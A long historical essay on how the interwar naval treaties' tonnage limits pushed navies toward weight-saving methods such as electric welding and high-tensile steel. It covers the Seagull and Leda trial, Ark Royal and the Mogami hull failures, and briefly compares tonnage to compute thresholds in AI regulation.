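# Weight-saving shipbuilding technologies under the interwar naval treaties

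## What did the treaties limit, and what did a ton of displacement pay for?

Between 1922 and the late 1930s, the main naval powers limited their warships by treaty, and they set most of the limits in tons of displacement. Displacement is the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first treaty at Washington in February 1922, and two more followed at London in 1930 and 1936. The victors of the First World War had already imposed tighter limits on Germany at Versailles in 1919.

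A limit on weight gave every navy a reason to build lighter. If a shipyard saved a hundred tons by welding a hull's plates instead of riveting them, the designers could use that weight for guns or armour and still declare the same displacement. Navies tried electric welding, stronger steels, aluminium alloys, high-pressure steam and diesel engines, in large part because of the treaties. As these methods improved, tonnage became a poorer measure of a ship's fighting power. Regulators of artificial intelligence now face a similar difficulty. Some rules and proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for its capability, but better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability.

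### The limits

When the Washington conference opened in November 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading into a building race that Britain, nearly bankrupt after the war, could not afford. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) describes how the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed to stop all construction of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap older ones until the fleets stood in a fixed ratio of tonnage. The powers accepted this with changes, but they could not agree on how many cruisers to allow. Britain thought it needed 70 to police its empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese wanted, so the delegates limited only the individual ship, not the number of cruisers or their total tonnage. They took the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns from an existing British class, the Hawkins.

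| Treaty | Powers bound | Limits on each ship | Limits on the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1919 | Germany | Armoured ships 10,000 tons; light cruisers 6,000; destroyers 800; torpedo boats 200 | In commission: 6 battleships, 6 light cruisers, 12 destroyers, 12 torpedo boats; no submarines |
| Washington, 1922 | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Capital ships 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns; aircraft carriers 27,000 tons (two per power up to 33,000) and 8-inch guns; other warships 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns | Capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy; a similar scale for carriers; no total for cruisers or smaller ships |
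| London, 1930 (totals in the order United States, British Commonwealth, Japan) | United States, British Commonwealth, Japan (France and Italy did not become parties) | Destroyers 1,850 tons and 5.1-inch guns; submarines 2,000 tons, with a few exceptions | Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches: 180,000, 146,800 and 108,400 tons; other cruisers: 143,500, 192,200 and 100,450; destroyers: 150,000, 150,000 and 105,500; submarines: 52,700 each |
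| London, 1936 | United States, British Commonwealth, France; Italy from 1938 | Capital ships 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns (16-inch if a Washington power stayed out); carriers 23,000 tons; new cruisers 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns; submarines 2,000 tons | None |

The Washington treaty did not define cruisers separately. It defined a capital ship as any warship, other than a carrier, above 10,000 tons or with a gun above 8 inches, so smaller warships were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Cruisers of the maximum size quickly became normal. According to a 1927 newspaper report in Papers Past, the National Library of New Zealand's archive, most cruisers then under construction had the largest displacement and armament permitted. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), an American writer complained that the conference had created a type no navy could do without, though European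 navies' experience in the First World War gave no reason to build it.

The 1930 treaty closed the gap that the British had insisted on at Washington by giving the three largest navies a total tonnage for each category. It also restricted large destroyers, allowing a navy to put no more than 16 per cent of its destroyer tonnage into ships above 1,500 tons (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The 1936 agreement dropped the totals. It limited only the size and guns of each ship and required the parties to tell one another what they were building (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Japan had already given notice that it would leave the system. The notes to the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)* record that in 1938 the remaining powers concluded that Japan was building capital ships above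 35,000 tons and raised the ceiling to 45,000.

### What counted as a ton

The tonnage limits meant little until the powers agreed on how to weigh a ship, because a warship's displacement changes from day to day as it burns fuel. The American delegates objected to the obvious solution, which was to weigh every ship with an agreed fraction of its fuel and stores on board. According to Naval Gazing, they objected because American ships needed enough fuel to cross the Pacific, while Italian ships could stay in the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, an American ship of a given tonnage would have less weight left for guns and armour than an Italian one.

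The delegates therefore left fuel out of standard displacement. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) defines this as the displacement of the ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea" but "without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Feed water is the water that the boilers turn into steam. Ammunition, stores, provisions and the crew's fresh water all count. The treaty uses the long ton of 2,240 pounds (1,016 kg). A treaty ton is one long ton of standard displacement counted against a limit.

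No ship went to sea at standard displacement. A navy's own constructors calculated the figure, and its government reported it along with the ship's length, beam and draught. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. It also left some room for interpretation, because the definition covered whatever stores and implements a navy intended to carry in war. Naval Gazing mentions in the comments on its article that a navy could keep the compartments of a ship's underwater protection dry most of the time, and so avoid counting the liquid meant to fill them. The Treaty of Versailles was vaguer still, as Article 190 allowed Germany 10,000 tons of "displacement" without defining the loading.

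Because the treaty limits counted the weight of engines but not of fuel, they favoured light engines over fuel-efficient ones. Longer range still used up displacement, since the fuel tanks and the larger hull needed to hold them counted toward the limits. The 1931 article from the U.S. Naval Institute estimated that Britain, with bases along the world's trade routes, could manage with light cruisers of 6,500 tons, while the United States needed ships of 9,000 tons or more, a difference of at least 2,500 tons.

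### The weight budget

Naval architects keep a warship's weight as a budget, under headings that they call weight groups. The usual ones are hull, machinery, armour, armament and equipment, and standard displacement is their sum:

standard displacement = hull + machinery + armour + armament + equipment

Armour, armament and ammunition make up the military load. If a treaty fixes the total at 10,000 tons, the military load can grow only by as much as the other weight groups shrink. *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships*, a Royal Navy engineering paper from the years after the Washington Treaty, states that adding armour or armament meant reducing machinery weight or worsening the crew's living conditions.

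The Royal Navy paper lists the weight of each part of a cruiser's machinery per unit of power. Boilers weigh 13.1 pounds per shaft horsepower (the power delivered to the propeller shafts) and make up 28.5 per cent of the total, so the complete plant must weigh about 46 pounds per shaft horsepower. At that rate, the British Kent class, heavy cruisers of the mid-1920s with 80,000 shaft horsepower, would have had roughly 1,640 tons of machinery, or 16 per cent of a 10,000-ton ship. The American Pensacola class, with 107,000 shaft horsepower, would have had about 2,200 tons, or 22 per cent of the 10,000-ton limit. These are estimates, and the American one is less certain because American machinery may not have weighed the same as British.

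Armour could be a small part of the total. On the French cruiser Duquesne, one of the first pair that France built to the treaty, it weighed 430 metric tons, according to Navypedia. That is about 4 per cent of the permitted displacement and perhaps a quarter of the weight of the Kent's engines and boilers. The hull structure was the heaviest part of a cruiser of this kind. Besides the hull, armour and machinery, the remaining weight was guns, ammunition, equipment, stores and crew.

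Navies cared about modest savings because trimming a large weight group such as machinery by a small percentage could free enough weight to add substantially to a smaller group such as armour. In a plant of 80,000 shaft horsepower, every pound per shaft horsepower that engineers removed saved 36 tons. A reduction from 46 pounds per shaft horsepower to 40 would have saved about 214 tons, which is half the weight of all the armour on the Duquesne.

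A ship could benefit from saved weight only if her designers predicted the saving before she was built. A press report in Utah Digital Newspapers describes how the US Navy, afraid that its first treaty cruisers would exceed 10,000 tons, paid the builders bonuses for saving weight, and how the builders responded by using electric welding on a new scale and aluminium wherever they could. The first eight ships each came out about 1,000 tons under the limit, with the Pensacola at about 9,100 tons. By then the hulls were built, and it was too late to use the spare weight for armour. It was more than twice the weight of the armour on the Duquesne.

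### Why savings compound

In the budget so far, each ton saved on the hull allows one more ton of guns. This is right when total displacement is fixed, but if the total can change, adding a ton of dead weight increases it by more than a ton.

If a shipyard's methods add 100 tons to the hull of a warship whose guns, armour thickness and speed are fixed, the ship ends up several hundred tons bigger with no more fighting power. The extra weight makes the ship float deeper, so the designer enlarges the hull to carry it. The larger hull needs more plating, heavier frames and more armour to cover its longer side. It also needs more power to reach the same speed, which means heavier machinery and more structure to support it. These additions require a larger hull again, but each round is smaller than the last, so the design eventually settles.

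A line of algebra shows where it settles. Let W be the ship's displacement and let *s* be the share of it that has to grow in step with the ship, chiefly hull and machinery. Let F be the weight that stays the same whatever the ship's size, such as the guns and their ammunition. Then:

W = sW + F, and so W = F / (1 − s)

One extra ton of fixed weight raises the displacement by 1 / (1 − s) tons, where s is the share of the ship's weight that grows in proportion to its displacement. The multiplier is 2 if s is one half and 4 if s is three quarters. The formula simplifies the real calculation, since at a constant speed, for example, the machinery grows rather more slowly than the ship, but it correctly shows that the multiplier rises with s.

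A practitioner's 1937 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, comparing riveting with welding, also estimated that each ton of extra hull weight added two to four tons of displacement, depending on the type of ship, if the ship was to keep its military features. The article does not show how the figure was calculated. However, it argued for a return to more riveting, and a high multiplier weakened that case, which makes the estimate more credible. The article answered this objection by saying that nobody had accurate figures for how much hull weight welding saved in each type of ship, and that the net saving might be too small for a return to riveting to require a larger ship. The multiplier therefore looks reasonable as a rule of thumb, but the weight saving to which it should be applied was still open to dispute in 1937.

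The gain from a weight saving should not be counted twice. If better methods save 200 tons of hull on a 10,000-ton cruiser, the ship gains only 200 tons of military load within the treaty limit. The multiplier is used to estimate the ship's equivalent tonnage, which is how large a ship with the same military features would have been if built with the methods of 1922. On the 1937 estimate, that would be between 10,400 and 10,800 tons. The ship still counts as 10,000 treaty tons, which is 400 to 800 tons less than its equivalent tonnage.

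A limit on the total tonnage of a category rewards lighter building in another way, because a navy can use the weight saved to build more ships. From 1930 the United States had 143,500 tons for cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less. That was enough for fifteen ships of 9,000 tons, and nearly a sixteenth, or twenty-two ships of 6,500 tons. Few engineering improvements could have made that much difference, but any saving that let a designer fit the same features into a smaller hull helped a navy build more ships. The Washington rules for cruisers had offered no such reward, and encouraged navies to build each ship to 10,000 tons with as much in it as possible.

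### Three ways to get a stronger ship

When a new cruiser carried more guns than its rivals on the same declared tonnage, weight-saving technology was only one possible explanation. The navy might have found a way to do the same job with less weight, as welding promised to do for hulls. It might instead have given up something else, or the ship might have weighed more than the navy admitted. Only better engineering increased what a navy could fit into each ton. A sacrifice moved weight from one feature to another, and an overweight ship did not meet the limit.

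The trade-offs are clearest in the drawings that American designers made for the Pensacola class. The first, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A"* (2008), dates from November 1923. It had twelve 8-inch guns and a speed of 34 knots, but no armour except light plating on the conning tower, the armoured post from which officers would steer the ship in battle. It was still too heavy and too expensive. *Light Cruiser ... Design # 1*, from about January 1925, kept the twelve guns but cut the speed to 32.5 knots to allow some protection. *Light Cruiser ... Design # 5*, from the same month, had a speed of 33 knots and light armour. In *Light Cruiser ... Design # 9*, the Navy's construction bureau removed three of the guns to show its superiors what it would take to hold down size and cost. The ships as built had ten guns, a speed of 32.5 knots and an armour belt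 between 2.5 and 4 inches thick. The sequence of designs covers fourteen months, too short a time for shipbuilding methods to have changed much, and the designs differ mainly in what the designers gave up.

*Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions* (Sims, Bosworth and colleagues, 2005) describes French and Italian cruisers of the period, by contrast, as "interceptors", whose designers gave up range and much else for speed and armament. Someone who compared only their guns and speed with those of a British cruiser might well have credited the French or Italians with superior engineering. Americans also disagreed about their own designs. The 1931 writer at the U.S. Naval Institute thought that treaty cruisers had given up the speed they needed to catch light cruisers for guns and protection that still would not let them survive against a battle line.

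Published descriptions gave some indication of a ship's range and armour, but they left out much else that a designer could give up to save weight. *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships* compares two imaginary 10,000-ton cruisers with the same speed and protection, one of which has more guns. If both designs are equally good, the paper argues, the ship with more guns must have lost something else, perhaps the durability of its engines, or how fast its guns load or how high they elevate. The paper was written by naval engineers with an interest in defending their own heavier machinery, and they allowed too little for real improvement (they conceded only "small changes" from special materials). But their warning is sound, and the paper's own figures support it. A battleship's plant works out at a little over 100 pounds per shaft horsepower, more than double the cruiser's. Part of the reason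 is that battleships had slower propellers and many small boilers and engines, with duplicates in case of damage. A navy could therefore report a lighter plant without better engineering, by fitting fewer duplicates and accepting a greater risk of breakdown.

Some ships exceeded the treaty limits. Naval Gazing calls the Japanese Mogami class probably the worst offender. In a comment thread, it guesses, without giving a calculation, that a navy could hide an overrun of perhaps 30 per cent behind false draught figures before other governments grew suspicious. An overrun half that size would be 1,500 tons on a 10,000-ton cruiser, about the weight of the Kent's entire machinery. Not every overrun was a plain deception. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga, converted from unfinished battlecruisers, displaced 36,000 tons against a ceiling of 33,000. The United States argued that a clause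 allowing 3,000 tons of extra protection for existing ships covered the difference, and officially listed both at 33,000.

All of these ships looked alike on paper to a foreign naval staff, which saw a declared tonnage, a list of guns and a speed. For the Deutschland class, armoured ships with 11-inch guns, the Germans had used better engineering, but they had also given up protection and speed that a battleship or a cruiser would have had, and exceeded the tonnage limit. The U.S. State Department's notes on Versailles attributed the class's striking power to a welded hull and other ways of saving weight "within the tonnage limit of 10,000 tons".

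## How much weight did electric welding save, and what went wrong with it?

Shipyards of the early 1920s joined steel plates with rivets, which are steel pins with a head at one end. Workers pushed each rivet red-hot through matching holes in two plates and hammered the plain end into a second head. As the rivet cooled, it shrank and clamped the plates together. Electric welding, which melts the plates into one another, joined them with less steel. Most estimates from the period put the saving at 10 to 20 per cent of the weight of a hull's structure, and the one careful comparison of two ships found a saving of 10 per cent.

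### Where the weight came from

Rivets can only join pieces of metal that lie flat against each other, so neighbouring plates in a riveted hull overlapped along their edges. Where two plates met end to end, the yard riveted both to a strip of steel, called a strap, that covered the joint. The bars that stiffened the plating also needed a surface for rivets, so yards used L-shaped angle bars with one leg flat against the plate.

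A welder can join two plates edge to edge with a butt weld, which fills the gap between them with molten steel. He can also stand a flat bar upright on a plate and run a fillet weld along the corner. Neither joint needs the overlaps, straps and extra legs used in riveting.

Take a piece of plating half an inch thick that has to cover 20 feet by 5 feet. Steel of that thickness weighs 20.4 pounds per square foot. With typical dimensions for the joints, the two methods compare as follows:

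| Item | Riveted | Welded |
|---|---|---|
| Plate covering 100 square feet | 2,040 lb | 2,040 lb |
| 5-inch overlap along one long edge | 170 lb | none |
| 10-inch strap across one short end | 85 lb | none |
| Heads of about 240 rivets | 30 lb | none |
| Total | 2,325 lb | 2,040 lb |

The welded piece is 12 per cent lighter. The weld metal adds almost no weight, since most of it refills a groove that the yard has cut in the plate edges. Welding can save more on stiffeners, where a flat bar can replace an angle bar. An angle bar of 6 by 3 inches, three-eighths of an inch thick, weighs about 11 pounds a foot, while a flat bar of the same depth and thickness weighs less than 8. The flat bar omits the leg that lay against the plate, where it did little to stop the plating from bending.

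Rivet holes also weakened the plates. Three-quarter-inch holes spaced three inches apart remove a quarter of the steel along their line, and a plate in tension is only as strong as the steel that remains. Brooksbank points out in *Arc Welding in the Construction and Repair of Ships* that a full-depth butt weld has at least the cross-section of the plate, so in principle a designer could use thinner plates. In *Electric Arc Welding in Shipbuilding*, a paper on merchant ships, Adam, Hunter and colleagues (1935) accepted that argument but set limits to it. Waves bend a hull both ways, so a plate in tension one moment is in compression the next, and a thin plate buckles. Every plate also needed extra thickness to allow for rust, however good its joints were.

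### Heat, shrinkage and cracks

In arc welding, an electric current jumps from a thin steel rod, the electrode, to the plates. The heat melts the plate edges and the tip of the rod, whose metal runs into the joint and sets. If the rod is bare, the molten steel takes up oxygen and nitrogen from the air and becomes brittle and full of tiny bubbles as it sets. A coating on the rod prevents much of this by giving off gas and melting into a slag that covers the weld. The naval architect and historian D. K. Brown, in *Early Welding for the Royal Navy*, dates the first coated electrode to 1907. When Portsmouth Dockyard began testing welds in 1917, the joints held well in a straight pull, but bend tests showed that they were far less ductile than the plate around them.

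German yards still preferred bare or lightly coated rods in 1935. W. Strelow, a Hamburg engineer whose paper appeared alongside that of Adam and colleagues, admitted that thickly coated rods made better welds when used well. But a ship needs many vertical and overhead welds, and there an average welder using thickly coated rods tended to trap slag inside the joint. Strelow preferred welds of modest quality that were about as good in difficult positions as in easy ones. He added that welded ships had survived collisions that, judging by laboratory tests, should have broken such brittle joints. Strelow was not a neutral witness, because he had built Germany's first welded ship.

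Every yard had trouble with shrinkage, whatever rods it used. Molten steel contracts as it cools and pulls the plates with it. A bulkhead (an upright wall inside the hull) could lose half an inch in 30 feet. If the plates were free to move, thin plating bulged between its stiffeners and whole hulls bent. Kreutzberg (1929), in *Welding for Ship Construction Saves Weight, Reduces Cost*, reports a talk by James Owens, director of welding at the Newport News shipyard in Virginia. Owens showed photographs of a 46-foot German test vessel whose bow and stern had risen off the blocks during welding.

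If the surrounding structure held the plates still, the weld could not shrink fully as it cooled and stayed stretched. Engineers called the resulting tension locked-in or locked-up stress. It acted on the joint before the sea put any load on the ship, and nobody could calculate it well. Owens recalled that in his early years butt welds quite often failed hours after the welder had finished, with a noise like a cannon.

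Yards dealt with shrinkage mainly by planning the order of the work. Strelow advised them to weld each group of parts separately, so that it could shrink freely, and only then join it to its neighbours. In the shell, that meant finishing the short joints within each row of plates before starting the long seams between rows. Riveters had never needed such a plan because they built ships in a habitual order.

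Another advantage of rivets became clear only during the Second World War. A crack in a riveted hull usually stopped at the edge of the plate, but in a welded hull, as Brown explains, it could run indefinitely. About 1,000 of the 2,710 Liberty ships, the American wartime freighters, had structural problems, most of them minor. Poorly designed details and careless work caused many of the failures, but the steel was also at fault. The American tanker Schenectady, which fractured during the war, was built of steel that yards knew to be acceptable for riveted ships. According to TWI, a British welding research organisation, the investigators questioned whether such steel was good enough for welded ones.

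### The case for rivets, and a test of it

By the mid-1930s some shipbuilders thought that welding had gone too far. A 1937 U.S. Naval Institute paper defending rivets blamed the treaties, which had put a premium on saving weight. It argued that because the treaties were ending, it was time to consider welding's drawbacks.

His main complaint was that welding was slow. American yards had built riveted destroyer hulls in thirty days during the First World War, and he thought six months would be optimistic for a welded one in the same conditions. Men fitting machinery had to wait until the hull had finished shrinking, and those setting up the plates could not work far ahead of the welders. Destroyers had thin plates and slender frames, and their welded decks and sides had hollows and ridges that showed through the paint. He also did not think welding was cheaper. A riveting gang cost more than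 a welder but completed about twice the length of joint in a day, and a welded ship needed more of the expensive men who fitted the plates together.

A riveting gang had four men, according to a wartime report on Time's *Science* pages, so a welder who did half as much work per day as a gang still did twice as much per man. The report put one welder's output even higher, equal to the whole gang's. But the 1937 writer was right that nobody had measured the cost of a complete ship, and he suggested building two sister ships at the same time, one riveted and one welded.

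The Royal Navy had already started in July 1936, when it ordered two Halcyon-class minesweepers from Devonport Dockyard, HMS Leda to be riveted and HMS Seagull to be welded throughout. The Admiralty gave the work to its own dockyard because commercial builders were still reluctant to weld, especially with such thin plating. An average of 20 welders worked on Seagull, with 41 at the peak. They built the sections of the double bottom upside down so that they could weld downwards as much as possible, and kept each section light enough for cranes that could lift only two and a half tons.

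Seagull's structure weighed 313 tons at launch. Welding saved 10 per cent, according to Brown's summary of results presented in 1939 by A. Nicholls, the manager in charge of construction. If Nicholls meant 10 per cent of the weight of the riveted Leda's structure, Leda's weighed about 348 tons and welding saved about 35 tons. Seagull's captain reported that the ship floated three inches higher than its riveted sisters, which allows a rough check. A hull of about 245 by 33 feet sinks an inch for roughly every 13 or 14 tons added, so three inches represents about 40 tons.

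However, the ships differed in more than their joints. Leda had transverse frames, which run around the hull like ribs. Seagull's frames ran lengthwise, which helps a hull resist bending in waves, so they may account for some of the saving. Two other factors reduced the saving. Leda's bulkheads were already welded, and the dockyard had ordered Seagull's steel as if for a riveted ship, which limited the designer's options. Nicholls expected a larger saving from an unconstrained design. Ten per cent is therefore a fair figure for what a yard gained by moving from rivets to welding and redesigning the structure to suit, but not for the effect of the joints alone.

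The trial's cost results contradicted the 1937 writer, though less strongly than the published figures suggest. The welded Seagull cost less to build than Leda. Much of the saving came from water testing, in which the yard fills compartments with water to look for leaks; this cost 45 per cent less on Seagull. But Nicholls counted only direct labour, without overheads, and Brown thinks he should have charged Seagull for the school that trained its welders. Nicholls himself concluded only that welding need not raise the cost if the welders and supervisors were efficient.

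The welded Seagull took longer to build than the riveted Leda. Brown describes Seagull's structure as taking "a little longer". According to Mason (2003), in *HMS LEDA (N 93)*, Leda was laid down on 16 November 1936 and launched on 8 June 1937, 204 days later. Seagull was on the slip from 15 February to 28 October 1937, or 255 days, a quarter longer. Time on the slip depends on more than the method of joining plates, and Seagull was the yard's first attempt at an all-welded warship, but the comparison does not support the idea that welding was already quicker.

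The dockyard kept distortion under control. At launch, Seagull was a quarter of an inch shorter than its design length, and the forward end of the keel had lifted by an inch and three quarters. In service it leaked and vibrated less than riveted ships, and ran faster on less fuel. Its captain put part of the extra speed down to the smooth shell, which had no overlapping plates, although the 1937 writer had claimed that riveting gave the smoother hull. Seagull spent much of the war in the Arctic, and Brown found no reports of trouble with the hull.

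### Larger British ships

The figures for weight saved on larger warships are estimates by their designers and builders, because no navy built the same large ship in both riveted and welded form. The best documented British case is the aircraft carrier Ark Royal, which Cammell Laird built at Birkenhead in the mid-1930s. The Admiralty had a strong reason to save weight, because it had designed the ship to 22,000 tons in the hope that the 1936 treaty would make that the limit for carriers.

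The yard welded about 65 per cent of Ark Royal's structure, including the bulkheads, the decks, the upper part of the shell and all of the forward 100 feet. According to Brown, welding saved about 500 tons, equal to half the weight of the ship's armament. This was only 2.3 per cent of the ship's 22,000 tons, because the hull structure was only part of that weight and the yard still riveted a third of the structure. As a rule of thumb, each ton of hull adds two to four tons of displacement, so a riveted Ark Royal with the same features would have displaced 23,000 to 24,000 tons.

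The builders found welding slightly more expensive than riveting, even after savings on plate preparation and water testing, partly because plates bowed between their stiffeners and were costly to straighten. But Lillicrap, who ran the Admiralty's cruiser design, had concluded in 1936 that welded and riveted work cost about the same per ton, so a lighter hull cost less. The evidence from Seagull, Ark Royal and the cruisers suggests that the two methods cost nearly the same and that the choice depended on weight and time.

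Ark Royal's designers also feared a serious flaw in its torpedo protection, which relied on a thick welded bulkhead inside the hull. The Admiralty tested a full-size copy with explosives, and the diaries of Sir Stanley Goodall, the Director of Naval Construction, suggest that the bulkhead failed badly, when it was too late to change the ship. After a torpedo sank Ark Royal in 1941, Goodall worried that the bulkhead was to blame, but he later learned that it was not.

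Cruisers had less welding. Chatham Dockyard welded the shell and main deck of the cruiser Arethusa over the forward 80 feet, as well as the other decks, the superstructure and most of the internal framing. The amount of welding varied between yards, and Brown thinks this explains much of the unusually wide spread in the finished weights of the Leander and Arethusa classes. If so, ships of the same design could differ in treaty tonnage depending on which yard built them.

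### American practice

American yards took to welding earlier than British ones, but they too began with the parts that mattered least to the strength of the ship. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1928) explained that designers could not yet fully rely on welds in the main girders. They could weld parts that needed only local strength, and if those welds proved reliable at sea, the next ship might have more. A year later, according to Kreutzberg, Owens urged Congress to pay for an all-welded cruiser, or at least a destroyer or submarine, because private yards could not afford the experiments. *Welding. All-welded garbage lighter, YG16* (Wallin and Schade, 1931), published by the Navy's construction bureau, is an account of an all-welded vessel.

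Inspection improved at about the same time. An inspector can judge the surface of a weld by eye but not its inside. Marine Review's *The Importance of Welding in the Building of Ships* (1931) reports that the US Navy, which had been reluctant to approve welding even for less vital parts, accepted welded boilers for its new cruisers once the specification required an X-ray of every joint. The X-rays showed a defect in one of the 24 boilers supplied, and the makers rebuilt it.

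The figures that welding's supporters gave for its savings varied widely:

| Structure | Weight saved | Cost saved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American floating target | 11% | 25% | Owens, in Kreutzberg |
| Bulkheads in German ships | 47% | not given | Owens, in Kreutzberg |
| Ships at the Wilhelmshaven navy yard | up to 12% | about 3% | Head of construction, in Marine Review |
| American cargo ship Carolinian | 20% (estimate) | 25% (estimate) | Time's *Science* |
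| American wartime merchant hulls | 13% | not given | Time |

The saving was largest for bulkheads, perhaps because they are mostly thin plate and stiffeners, where welding removes the most steel. Figures for complete hulls range from 12 to 20 per cent, and the highest is an estimate for a new ship. Seagull's figure is lower, at 10 per cent, but it is more reliable than the others because it is the only one supported by a comparison with a riveted sister ship and a published account of the differences.

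By 1937 American yards were welding so much of their destroyers that a writer at the U.S. Naval Institute wanted them to cut back. Even so, the prewar destroyers the Navy exposed to atomic bombs at Bikini in 1946 were part riveted and part welded, and most of the larger warships there were essentially riveted. Merchant builders were just as cautious about welding large ships. According to Time, the only large all-welded ships built in the United States before the freighter Exchequer, finished in about 1940, were tankers. It is hard to say how much welding lightened the first American treaty cruisers, because their builders also used aluminium.

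### Taigei and Mogami

The Japanese Navy went much further. In 1933 it built the Taigei, a submarine depot ship, with an all-welded hull, and saved about 15 per cent of the weight. Because of that result, it designed the four large cruisers of the Mogami class with almost entirely welded hulls. It built them of a high-tensile steel, which was stronger than the mild steel used in most ships but much harder to weld.

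Mogami cracked seriously on its trials. On 26 September 1935, it and the rest of the Fourth Fleet met a typhoon during manoeuvres off the north-east coast of Japan. Kobayashi, in *The 4th Fleet incident*, describes wrinkles in the plating of the welded bow that had been there since the ship was built. They grew in the storm, and the main structure began to give way. The bow shook, and the crew heard strange noises near the main guns. The hull warped so badly that the turrets could no longer turn, according to RealClearHistory (2022), a popular account. Taigei, which had seemed to prove that electric welding worked, had wrinkled deck plates too.

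The Navy removed all of Mogami's shell plating. According to Brown, the new plating was riveted high-tensile steel in the middle of the ship, where the hull bends most, and welded mild steel at the ends. Japanese yards went back to riveting joints that were critical to a ship's strength.

Welding was only part of the problem. The storm did the worst damage to two older destroyers, Hatsuyuki and Yugiri, which lost their bows. Kobayashi attributes this to hulls that were too weak for the waves. Designers then assumed that waves were twenty times as long as they were high, but the fleet met waves only about ten times as long as their height. Waves that steep raised the stress in the destroyers by 45 per cent amidships and 69 per cent forward. The ships were also heavier than planned. Rivets worked loose even on the cruiser Myoko. Kobayashi concludes that welding did not directly cause the disaster,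 though the investigators found that ships with welded main structures were often too weak. He traces the weakness to the treaties, which had led the Navy to sacrifice hull strength for more guns.

The repair is good evidence that the Japanese constructors blamed the combination of welding and strong steel, since they kept the steel and some of the welding but no longer used the two together. The Dutch cruiser De Ruyter, built in the Netherlands between 1933 and 1936, also had an all-welded hull, apparently without any problems. The welded hulls of the German Deutschland class had a fair number of cracks, none serious. An all-welded cruiser was therefore possible in the mid-1930s, but Mogami combined welding with a difficult steel and a design that had little strength to spare.

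### Why the Royal Navy started late

Britain was well placed to lead in welded shipbuilding, but the Royal Navy built almost nothing by welding in the ten years after the Washington treaty, even though it was looking for ways to save weight. After the Portsmouth tests, a yard at Richborough in Kent had built a welded barge in 1918, reportedly saving 20 to 25 per cent in time and materials. In 1920 Lloyd's Register, which sets standards for merchant ships, issued rules for welded vessels, and Cammell Laird launched Britain's first all-welded ship, the Fullagar. The Fullagar ran aground in 1924 hard enough to push its bottom up by 11 inches over 1,500 square feet, but it stayed watertight, and the repairers pressed the plates back into shape with jacks.

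Part of the explanation lies in the shipbuilding industry. *The construction of a 'traditional' occupation*, Mutch's history of welding as a trade, describes yards short of work and money. To gain the full benefit of welding, a yard had to buy new electrical equipment and rearrange the way it built ships, when its owners were worried mainly about excess capacity. It also had to train welders, who might then leave for another employer, and settle with the unions which trade would do the work. Inspection was harder too, because one bad stretch of weld could ruin a joint, whereas the load on a bad rivet was carried by its neighbours. Good welders were scarce even in the naval dockyards, where by one account only 30 to 40 per cent of the men trained were fit to work on new ships.

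These obstacles explain the slow adoption of welding in private yards better than in the Navy, because the Admiralty owned dockyards and could order them to experiment, as it did with Seagull. A long list of small difficulties held the method back. Chatham, for example, had to make some of its own electrodes. Open hostility does not seem to have been the problem. C. E. Sherwin, one of the constructors who brought welding to Chatham, told Brown shortly before his death that it had had very few opponents.

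Brown also argues that the treaty itself delayed welding. The Admiralty responded to the tonnage limit by using much more high-tensile "D quality" steel and more aluminium, and nobody could weld either reliably. Even in 1936, Lillicrap warned that too many welds in D steel had failed without explanation for designers to trust them. A British designer in the 1920s could lighten a hull by riveting thinner plates of high-tensile steel or by welding mild steel. The Navy chose high-tensile steel, which needed no new equipment or skilled trade.

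## What did stronger steels and light alloys add?

A stronger steel let designers use thinner plates, but it always saved less weight than its extra strength suggested, and very little where plates were liable to buckle. The Royal Navy's D quality steel, sold as Ducol, was more than a third stronger than mild steel. It could make a plate in tension about a quarter lighter, but the same plate in compression only about 5 per cent lighter. Aluminium alloys saved more weight per part but were suitable for fewer uses.

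### Strength, stiffness and rust

Steel stretches slightly under a load and springs back afterwards, unless the stress (force per unit of cross-section) exceeds its yield strength. Beyond that point it stretches permanently, and at a higher stress, its tensile strength, it breaks. Designers kept the stress in a hull well below the yield strength, so a steel with a higher yield strength could safely carry more load on the same cross-section.

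In tension the calculation is simple. If P is the pull on each inch of a plate's width and σ is the stress that the designer permits, the plate needs a thickness of

t = P / σ

In compression a thin plate tends to buckle, as a ruler does when someone presses on its ends. For a long plate between stiffeners that run in the direction of the load, buckling begins at a stress of about

σ_b = 4π²E / [12(1 − ν²)] × (t / b)²

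Here b is the distance between stiffeners, E is the stiffness of the material and ν is a constant, about 0.3 for steel. The formula does not include yield strength, and E is about 30 million pounds per square inch for both mild steel and armour steel, so the designer can raise the buckling stress only by using thicker plate or closer stiffeners. If the formula gives a stress above the yield strength, the plate yields before it buckles.

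Mild steel yields at about 40,000 pounds per square inch, so with a safety factor of two, a half-inch plate with stiffeners 24 inches apart can carry a pull of 10,000 pounds per inch of width. D steel yields at about 55,000, so a plate only 0.36 inches thick can carry the same pull. In compression, however, the thinner plate buckles at about 25,000 pounds per square inch, less than the 27,500 produced by the same load. The mild steel plate would yield before it buckled, since its buckling stress is about 47,000.

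The designer could make the D steel plate thicker, until it failed at the same load as the mild steel one, or move the stiffeners closer together. With flat-bar stiffeners six inches deep and three-eighths of an inch thick, the weights work out as follows:

| Plate | Thickness | Stiffener spacing | Weight per square foot, with stiffeners | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild steel | 0.50 in | 24 in | 24.2 lb | – |
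| D steel, tension only | 0.36 in | 24 in | 18.7 lb | 23% |
| D steel, thicker to prevent buckling | 0.47 in | 24 in | 23.1 lb | 4% |
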